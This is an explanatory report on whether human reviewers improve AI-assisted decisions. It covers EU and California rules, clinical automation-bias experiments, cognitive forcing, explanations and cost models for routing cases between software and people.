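Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do all these things, but it does not generally require anyone to decide each case, or even to look at it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act lets legislators waive this for police and border control. An agency could therefore give its overseer a working stop button, comply with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 by letting software refuse claims alone.

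The EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody has explained how to do this or who the person should be, and that workplaces penalise employees who override the system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

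### A law that makes a clinician decide

Under California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, a health insurer may not let AI deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The clinician has to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so signing the software's refusal without doing this would not comply.

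SB 1120 also addresses the concern about judging people by their statistical resemblance to others. It bars an insurer's software from basing its determination solely on group data, which would rule out refusing a patient further rehabilitation just because most patients with the same injury go home after two weeks.

The law lets insurers automate refusals on other grounds, such as when the policy excludes a treatment. Because it is a state law, it doesn't cover employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law governs. It also sets no minimum time for the clinician's review, so a hurried clinician could claim to have considered everything.

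The rule's most useful feature is that it requires a human decision only when a patient may be denied care. Software may still approve care without a clinician, because a patient whose treatment is approved has not been wronged and doesn't need a hearing.

### Stakes instead of structure

If these arguments are right, the sign-off rule should require human involvement based on what the affected person could lose, not on how structured the task is. Stopping the warehouse worker's benefit because of her earnings is highly structured, and an examiner's signature would satisfy the rule. On this view, she should also be able to tell someone, ideally before the money stops, that the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name. Choosing which optional training courses to suggest to her takes some judgment, but software could do it without sign-off because she would lose almost nothing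 from a bad suggestion.

Signing an AI draft of her residual functional capacity would not be enough, because the examiner has to form a view of her pain, not just find the software's view acceptable. The sign-off rule also keeps this judgment with people, but for a different reason. A rule based on stakes would keep the decision with examiners even if software became better than them at this task.

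That stability means accepting more mistakes. In the earlier example, leaving every claim to the examiners instead of the software would mean ten more mistakes per hundred. Many of the people harmed would be claimants whom the policy was meant to respect, and being wrongly refused by a courteous examiner would still leave them unable to pay the rent.

SB 1120's one-way design avoids much of this harm. If software can grant a claim but only a person can refuse one, a deserving claimant is turned down only when both make a mistake. The agency will wrongly grant more claims, which may be tolerable for a benefit. Such errors are much less tolerable when one person's gain is another's loss, as with a scarce kidney or the release of a violent defendant. Anyone who insists on a human decision in such cases, knowing that software would do better, has to be willing to say how many extra mistakes they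 would accept to keep it.

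## Whether adding a human reviewer improves decisions

In the invented example of 100 claims, examiners using the software did better than examiners alone but worse than the software alone. Experiments with real people tend to find a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better.

### The averages

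Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people did a task with generative AI. Their similar 2024 analysis covered 106 experiments, mostly with older AI that classifies or predicts. The two sets of studies barely overlap, so the 2026 analysis is close to an independent repeat of the 2024 one.

The experiments measure success in different units, such as exam marks, error rates or minutes. To combine them, the researchers convert each result to Hedges' *g*, which compares the difference between two averages with how widely individual scores vary:

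*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two averages, and *s* is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical score lies from its group's average). *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples exaggerating the difference. If examiners' accuracy scores average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 would mean that AI raises the average to about 85.

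People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working without it. But in experiments that also measured AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower (0.18 to 0.52) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy. In 2024 the gain was 0.64 and the shortfall 0.23, which suggests that the switch to generative AI has not changed the pattern. Results for the newest models could still differ, because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish.

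The shortfall is the less certain of the two figures. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, include a score for AI alone, and leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the shortfall to 0.20. The comparison may also exaggerate the shortfall if "the better of the two" means whichever scored higher in the experiment, because when two scores are close, the higher one probably owes something to luck. If the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good, and each score were an average over 30 participants or test runs, luck alone would produce a shortfall of about 0.10. That could explain part of the 0.35, but hardly all of it.

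The results also differ greatly. More than 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so Social Security can't learn much about its own software from either average. Gains over people alone were larger in small experiments. This can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results, although a second test showed no sign of missing studies.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis of how well people and AI work together. They screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model checked separate samples of 30. That agent found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

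### When people and AI do better together

The strongest predictor of how much AI helped people was whether the person or the AI performed better alone. People gained a lot from AI that was better than they were, and much less from AI that was worse. AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, where someone has to choose an answer. In creative tasks, such as writing, people and AI were about equally good.

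The 2024 analysis has a clearer result on when a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which is what an agency considering sign-off needs to know. The combination did better than both when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that someone who is good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong. If so, a reviewer adds most on tasks where the AI is weak, which are the tasks where an agency has the least reason to use AI.

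People and AI also did better, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two alone, when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This fits the idea that different steps of a disability claim suit different arrangements. Crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for small payments, gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain.

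But these are correlations, and experiments in which people divided the work may also have used better AI or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately without correcting for the number of tests, so the link between dividing the work and synergy (*p* = 0.031) could be a coincidence.

Most of the experiments also test assistance, in which a participant gets help from AI and then produces an answer. Few test formal sign-off, in which someone approves a finished output and is accountable for it. The averages could therefore overstate how well sign-off works, because participants must at least think of an answer, whereas a reviewer can just click "approve". They could also understate it, because a real reviewer has a job and a reputation to lose.

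### Whether doctors notice wrong advice

A reviewer is supposed to stop the AI's mistakes, but average performance on mostly correct outputs is a poor measure of how well reviewers do this. Researchers measure it better by planting errors in the outputs, and they have done so most often in medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. Use was optional, and about 70% of each group used the recommendations,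 according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so if the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

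As expected, doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and a course in critical evaluation did not fully protect them from the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed AI left doctors worse off than no AI. It also cannot show that automation bias was the cause, because no group received the same errors from a human or printed source. A mistaken colleague or textbook might have misled the doctors just as much.

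In an experiment reported in *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice made the diagnoses less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers concluded that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice.

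So reviewers probably err mainly because the information they are given is wrong, not because a machine supplied it. If Social Security replaced AI drafts with drafts by junior examiners, the senior examiners who signed them might miss just as many mistakes. But the sign-off rule depends on reviewers catching wrong information, so the finding that they are generally bad at this does not support the rule.

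Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The problem predates generative AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study of mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

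### A machine that stops working

All of those experiments mixed good and bad advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether reviewers would notice an AI getting steadily worse. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but had edited its answers so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

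Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and those unaided answers did not get significantly worse. From the second block on, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided people. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

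In the group that answered first, participants' confidence in their first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. A doctor who has just read that a system is 96% accurate, and who rates their own skill with a stethoscope as average, has some reason to think the mistakes are their own. Whoever supplied the outdated figure is therefore partly responsible for the failure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction, because they can track results over many patients.

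The study has serious limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The AI always deteriorated in the same order and much faster than a real system probably would. Participants had only the recording, pictures of the sound, the patient's age group and sex, and the place on the body where the recording was made.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the study, Neely (2026) doubts that a claims assessor approving outputs fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. The assessor may be no more attentive, but can look up many answers, such as a claimant's pay, whereas the physicians could not look up whether a heart sound was abnormal. The study's result applies better to questions the assessor cannot look up, such as how much weight the warehouse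 worker can lift.

### Evidence that reviewers don't use

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn to distrust a bad system when they see how cases turn out. Two groups of doctors took part. Each doctor saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an experimental drug. A label from an AI described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered.

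The patients' labels did not affect their chance of recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

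| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Doctors' rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (105 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| First | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second (118 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By acting on the label, doctors lost much of the evidence that could have counted against it. In the first experiment, each doctor left on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had almost nobody to compare the treated ones with. The bail studies had the same problem, because nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But a lack of untreated patients does not excuse the ratings in the second experiment, where doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see most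 of them recover anyway.

Vinas and colleagues concede that this may have been reasonable deference. Doctors learn to follow established classifications, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease and were not warned that the AI was untested. Reasonable deference explains their decisions to treat better than it explains their ratings, which they could have based on the recoveries they saw. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a person. In an earlier version with members of the public, the researchers found the same pattern without presenting the labels as AI's work, which suggests that people trust labels in general and not AI in particular.

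*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, gives somewhat more encouraging results. It looked for signs that doctors were simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

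The doctors evidently were not copying the chatbot, but their notes would look the same if they had ignored it. The comparison also does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment. A doctor who meets the patient has another source of information, which participants in the other experiments lacked. An examiner who sees only the software's summary of the warehouse worker's file is more like those participants.

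### How one reviewer can make both mistakes

Human reviewers can accept an AI's wrong answers (automation bias) or dismiss its right ones (under-response). The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found both errors among clinicians. In 10 of the 57 studies it examined, researchers reported over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Others reported clinicians dismissing alerts or resisting the technology. Some found that trust collapsed after a visible error even though the AI was performing as well as expected, so the same doctor could rely on a system too much at first and too little later.

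The same reviewer can also make both mistakes in a single afternoon. Suppose that the AI gives yes-or-no answers and is right with probability *r*, and that the reviewer keeps a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Accuracy after review is then

*r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

In the last block of the heart-sound study, the AI was always wrong and participants were right 58% of the time, so they missed about 42% of its errors (*c* ≈ 0.58). If they missed the same share in the first block, where the AI was right on 90% of the sounds and participants on 81%, they also rejected about 16% of its correct answers (*k* ≈ 0.84).

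Sign-off by such a reviewer improves on the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 78% of the time. Review would raise the number of correct decisions per 100 claims from 70 to about 76, but would lower it from 90 to about 81. The estimate is rough because participants may have behaved differently in the last block, which had mismatched pictures. Still, it shows how the same reviewers can draw complaints both for meddling and for rubber-stamping.

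Reviewers may both reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice because they judge it by whether it agrees with them. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors often dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believed. A reviewer who judges the AI this way can catch its errors only if they already know the right answer, and their own errors go uncorrected unless they are willing to give way.

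Telling reviewers to be more sceptical therefore isn't enough. They would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, and if the AI is usually right, the second effect could easily be larger. Telling them to trust the AI would lead them to miss more errors. To reduce both mistakes, a remedy has to help reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Legal liability may also push reviewers to defer to AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who worries about this has a reason to defer even when they suspect the AI is wrong. Whether responsibility makes reviewers more careful therefore depends on which mistakes courts and employers punish.

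### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The most popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's, which researchers call cognitive forcing. An influential experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

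In the heart-sound study, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate overall than those who saw it first. In the last block they were less accurate, at 52% against 65%, though with 24 people in each group that difference may be due to chance. Answering first could have helped, because participants had often reached the right answer by themselves, but they then gave it up when the AI disagreed.

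Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, also compared the two orders, using a version of GPT-4 they had set up to discuss diagnoses. Seventy US doctors worked through up to six written cases. After the doctor and the AI had each given an opinion, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave theirs first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% afterwards.

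The trial was too small to show whether the 3-point gap between doctors who consulted the AI first and doctors who answered first was real. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was higher than both groups but not significantly so. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

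Everett and colleagues also noticed a problem that most advice about cognitive forcing overlooks. When the doctor went first, the AI could see the doctor's answer before giving its own supposedly independent one. This apparently swayed the AI, which would make its opinion less useful as a check. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did.

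An agency that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep each from influencing the other. The examiner could write down what the warehouse worker can still do before opening the software's assessment, and the software would not receive what she wrote. A second examiner could then decide the cases on which they disagreed. This takes a lot of labor, because someone has to do the full work on every case. It might be worth doing on a sample of cases, to measure how often the examiner and the software disagree and to help examiners keep their skills.

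The way doctors use the AI may matter as much as the order. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial in which ordinary access to an AI model did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring. Doctors without AI scored nearly the same in both trials, and the AI's own scores were also similar across the two, but only the structured discussion clearly improved doctors' scores. A comparison across two trials is weaker evidence than a randomised one, but it suggests that many doctors in the first trial had good advice available and benefited little from it.

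### Warnings and explanations

Qazi's group has since tested a way to tell doctors when to be suspicious. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set their expectations, and a numerical accuracy rating for each case with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the ratings of three AI models from different families.

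Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues call the cues a behavioural nudge, but the coloured light also gives the doctor new information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Reviewers in the other experiments lacked this information. Since the doctors got both cues together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

The planted errors may also have been easier to flag than natural ones. The researchers altered ChatGPT's answers, so nothing would have led the other models to make the same mistakes. When a model makes an error on its own, perhaps because the textbooks are misleading, models trained on similar material may make the same error and give the answer a green light. A doctor who has learned to rely on the light would then be less likely to check the answer closely.

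Another common proposal is to have the AI explain its advice, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the meta-analysis, people gained more from AI advice that came with explanations. But most AI advice in ordinary experiments is presumably correct, so anything that persuades people to follow it will tend to raise their average performance. Testing whether explanations help people judge advice requires cases where the advice is wrong.

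A study in Nature Medicine in August 2026 compared the effects of AI answers with and without written explanations on people looking at images of skin lesions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, among participants without medical training, a wrong AI answer reduced accuracy by 14.6%, and a wrong answer with an explanation reduced it by 21.1%. When the AI was right, explanations helped more than the answer alone. Explanations made people follow the AI in both cases, and often made them more confident in their answer whether or not it was correct.

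Primary care doctors were harder to sway. AI improved their accuracy by 25.8% without explanations and 17.7% with them, but the difference could be due to chance. With explanations, their confidence became better calibrated, so they had a better sense of when they might be wrong. That would help if reviewers could refer doubtful cases to a colleague, but not much if they had to approve or reject on the spot. According to MDedge, an earlier study in JAMA found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' accuracy.

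An explanation is most useful to a Social Security examiner if it points to something she can check. For example, she can open the page cited in "The claimant can lift 20 pounds, see page 412." Three fluent paragraphs on why people with this kind of injury can usually lift 20 pounds would give her more reasons to agree but nothing she could check.

### Dividing the work

The remaining remedy is to give the AI and the human reviewer different jobs. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), one of the few experiments on real sign-off, takes this approach. An AI system named AMIE interviewed people in simulated text consultations and proposed a diagnosis and treatment plan, but it could not give the patient any individual medical advice. A primary care doctor then reviewed the case and had to authorise the advice before the patient could get it.

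The researchers compared AMIE with two human groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care doctors, all under the same restriction and kind of oversight. AMIE's consultations were better than those of either human group, and the overseeing doctors strongly preferred them. The restriction may have disadvantaged the human groups, since clinicians normally give advice during a consultation.

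The trial shows that AI can prepare a case well for a doctor to sign. But every group had an overseeing doctor, so comparing the groups cannot show how much the doctor's approval added. An agency could measure this by saving each AI draft before review and having a panel score the draft and the signed version without knowing which was which. If the signed versions were no better, the examiners' time would be better spent elsewhere, and if they were worse, claimants would be losing benefits because of the review.

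## Which cases to automate and which to send to a person

Reviewers who improve the software's work on some claims may damage it on others, so an agency has to choose which claims are worth a reviewer's time. A simple cost rule, which is only an illustration and comes from no published study, shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that:

- *e* is the AI's error rate;
- *c* is the share of its errors that a reviewer fixes;
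- *f* is the share of its correct outputs that a reviewer spoils;
- *L* is the loss from each error;
- *r* is the cost of one review.

Review pays when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L*

The left side is the loss that a reviewer prevents in an average case. The right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the loss from new mistakes.

A hypothetical reviewer fixes 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. Each review costs $5 and each error costs $1,000. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, review prevents $30 of losses per case and costs $24 ($5 for the review and $19 for the errors it introduces), a gain of $6. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, review prevents $12 of losses and costs $24.60, a loss of $12.60. With these figures, review saves money when the AI's error rate is above about 4%.

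Higher stakes do not always make human review worthwhile. Even if reviews were free, this reviewer would create more errors than they fixed whenever the AI's error rate was below *f* ÷ (*c* + *f*), or about 3.2%. Below that rate, review does more harm as the loss per error grows, even though high stakes are the usual reason for requiring human sign-off. The exception is when the reviewer's mistakes do less harm than the AI's, as when examiners may overturn only refusals.

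*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The AI should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With a $5 review and a $1,000 error, it must be more than 99.5% likely to be right. The imperfect reviewer in the example lowers that threshold to about 96%, so an agency with weaker reviewers should send them fewer cases.

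### What an average error rate hides

Suppose the software makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 claims, an error rate of 2%. Reviewing every claim would lose $12,600. But if 11 of the 20 mistakes are among 100 claims that the software marked as doubtful, reviewing only those 100 would gain $4,320. The loss from reviewing every claim comes from the other 900, where the error rate is 1%.

The idea of selective automation is much older than chatbots. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits a researcher named Chow with formalising the trade-off that a system can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. According to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", in which either a model or a human expert decides each case.

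A cut-off that minimises total cost may still let through errors that an organisation considers unacceptable. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes setting limits on these errors in advance. If no cut-off meets the limits, the system doesn't qualify to act alone, and the organisation may not relax the cut-off after seeing the test errors. The proposal accounts for reviewers' mistakes and the cost of their time, but it is theoretical and doesn't measure either.

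### Comparing the person and the AI at each level of confidence

The cost rule treats a reviewer's skill as constant, but people are better at some cases than others, and what the AI tells them affects how well they do. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) presents a way to measure both at once.

One rule for automation applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability *x* that the statement is true, calibrated so that statements given that probability are true that often. A person who sees *x* gets the answer right with frequency *V*(*x*). If the software decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with frequency max(*x*, 1 − *x*), the larger of the two numbers. The rule is to automate wherever that frequency is higher than *V*(*x*).

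At *x* = 0.5 the AI is guessing and is right 50% of the time. People who saw a probability of 0.5 were right 62% of the time, so these cases should go to people. At *x* = 0.9 the AI is right 90% of the time, so a person is worth asking only if they would do better than that. In the experiment, people did worse than the AI at every probability above 0.69. At 0.81, for example, their estimated accuracy was 79%, slightly below the 81% they would have gotten by repeating the AI's answer.

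A perfectly rational reviewer would never do worse than the AI, because they could repeat its answer whenever they had nothing better. If all reviewers were like that, automation could save their time but not improve accuracy. It improves accuracy only because real people depart from good advice too often, as Dawes and his colleagues complained.

The method's main assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI gives them, not on how the AI words its advice or whether "70%" describes one kind of case or a blend of cases at 50% and 90%. If this holds, an organisation can measure *V* once and then predict how well any division of the work would perform, without testing each one.

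### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages. In July 2024 they had 1,501 Americans, recruited online, judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and could search the web, which GPT-4o could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance at another $20.

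The team used the results to estimate *V* and work out the best policy. Under that policy, the software decides when its probability is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people decide the rest, about 45% of statements. In September 2024, a new group of 2,000 participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table also includes full automation, which required no participants.

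| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person, without AI | 68.9% |
| A person, who sees the AI's probability every time | 72.3% |
| A person, who sees one of only three probabilities (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| The AI, every time | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person without AI advice | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person who sees its probability | 74.9% |

The best mixed policy was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, a synergy that experiments on people working with AI usually do not find. It also took less human time. People spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement with AI advice, but only about 20 seconds under the mixed policy, counting automated statements as zero.

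Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they were sent raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This makes sense because they were sent exactly the statements on which the AI's probability gave little information. An agency in the same position could leave the probability out of the files it sends to examiners, to avoid swaying them. If the law requires a person to decide every case, however, the probability is worth including, because showing it on every statement raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%.

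The first stage predicted the second fairly well, with every policy within 1.6 points of its forecast. The method underestimated how well people did without AI, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which violates the assumption that only the stated probability matters. The error was too small to change which policy was best.

Anyone who runs such a system can misjudge the people in it, because the AI passes them the hardest statements. Participants got only about 64% of these statements right when they received no advice from the AI, but the AI did worse on the same statements. A manager who compared the participants' accuracy with the AI's accuracy on the statements it kept would wrongly conclude that the people were the weak part of the system.

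People also need to know what kind of cases they are getting. If the software approves the statements it considers likely to be true and passes on the rest, false statements become much more common among those the reviewer sees. For one policy of this kind, Agarwal and colleagues predict that people would get 65.3% of the remaining statements right if they adjusted to the new mix, compared with 61.2% if they judged as before. An examiner who suddenly receives only doubtful claims would face the same problem.

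### The same calculation with a better model

Because *V* describes people, the team could combine it with a newer AI's probabilities and estimate the results without another experiment. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, Sol alone got 86.4% right. If a person decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best mix would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of statements.

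So people would still do a substantial share of the work but would add very little. The best mix gained an estimated 2.3 points over full automation with GPT-4o, and less than half a point with Sol. Most of the statements that Sol would pass on are close to the cut-offs, where a person and the AI do about equally well. Every 100 statements sent to people would yield only two or three extra right answers. If each review cost $5, a wrong answer would have to cost about $200 for the reviews to be worth paying for. A wrong answer on a benefit claim may well cost that much, but one on a trivia question probably doesn't.

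The projection assumes that people respond to an AI's probability as they did in 2024, which may no longer be true. After two more years with AI, people could trust it more, which would bring them closer to its accuracy and reduce the harm from having them decide everything. They might also check less and so add less on the hard statements. Only a new measurement of *V* would settle this.

Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the team examined were due to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The same faulty labels also affect people's scores, so it is hard to tell how they change the comparison. Sol also tended to give rounded probabilities, which made its confidence a cruder guide than GPT-4o's.

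### Where the result may not carry over

The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, not professionals who could lose their jobs over a mistake. Each question had only two possible answers. An assessment of the warehouse worker's residual functional capacity has many parts, such as how long she can stand and how much she can lift, so one probability can't describe it. The method extends to questions with more than two possible answers, but the organisation then has to estimate a more complicated *V*.

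The experiment also counted both kinds of error equally. If wrong refusals again do three times the harm of wrong grants, software should grant any claim with more than a 25% chance of qualifying. Software is then least useful for claims near 25% instead of 50%. An agency would have to measure how much harm examiners' errors cause at each probability, as well as how often examiners are right, and the range of claims it sent to them would shift accordingly.

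A separate experiment gives the approach weak support. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a policy that used the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead, and the participant's answer otherwise, was the most accurate. But the researchers calculated the policy's accuracy from answers that participants had given under another condition. They treat the policy only as a benchmark because nobody worked under it.

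### Radiologists make a different mistake

Professionals also fail to fully use AI advice, but apparently for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

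Both research teams estimated how much weight people gave to the AI and to their own information, where 1 is the right amount. The radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and their own reading 0.88, so they heavily discounted the AI but were fairly realistic about themselves. The online fact-checkers gave the AI 0.8, which is nearly right, but greatly overrated their own information at 1.6. When they reported being certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1.

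An agency would need different remedies for the two groups. The fact-checkers mostly knew how good the AI was, so telling them would do little. They needed to see their own error rates. The radiologists had already seen the AI's results on 50 example patients and still discounted it.

The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can count the same shadow on the lung twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out the consequences. If the person and the AI rely on largely the same information, automation is the best choice as soon as the AI is better than the person. If they share less information, the AI has to be better by some margin, because the person assisted by AI still has something to add. By this reasoning, an examiner who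 interviews the warehouse worker is harder to replace than one who reads the same file as the software.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray for one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and assumed that a missed diagnosis costs twice as much as a false alarm. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the X-rays, but their share levels off at 51%, most of which they should read without AI. For the rest, the AI's own decisions are at least as good, so there is no reason to involve a radiologist even when a mistake would be very costly.

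These results come from a 2019 AI system and radiologists who had only brief training with it. "Accuracy" means agreement with a panel of five chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. Still, although people made different kinds of mistakes in the two studies, both support letting the AI decide some cases and people decide others, with little to gain from having both work on the same case. A Swedish breast-screening trial took a more cautious approach and used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

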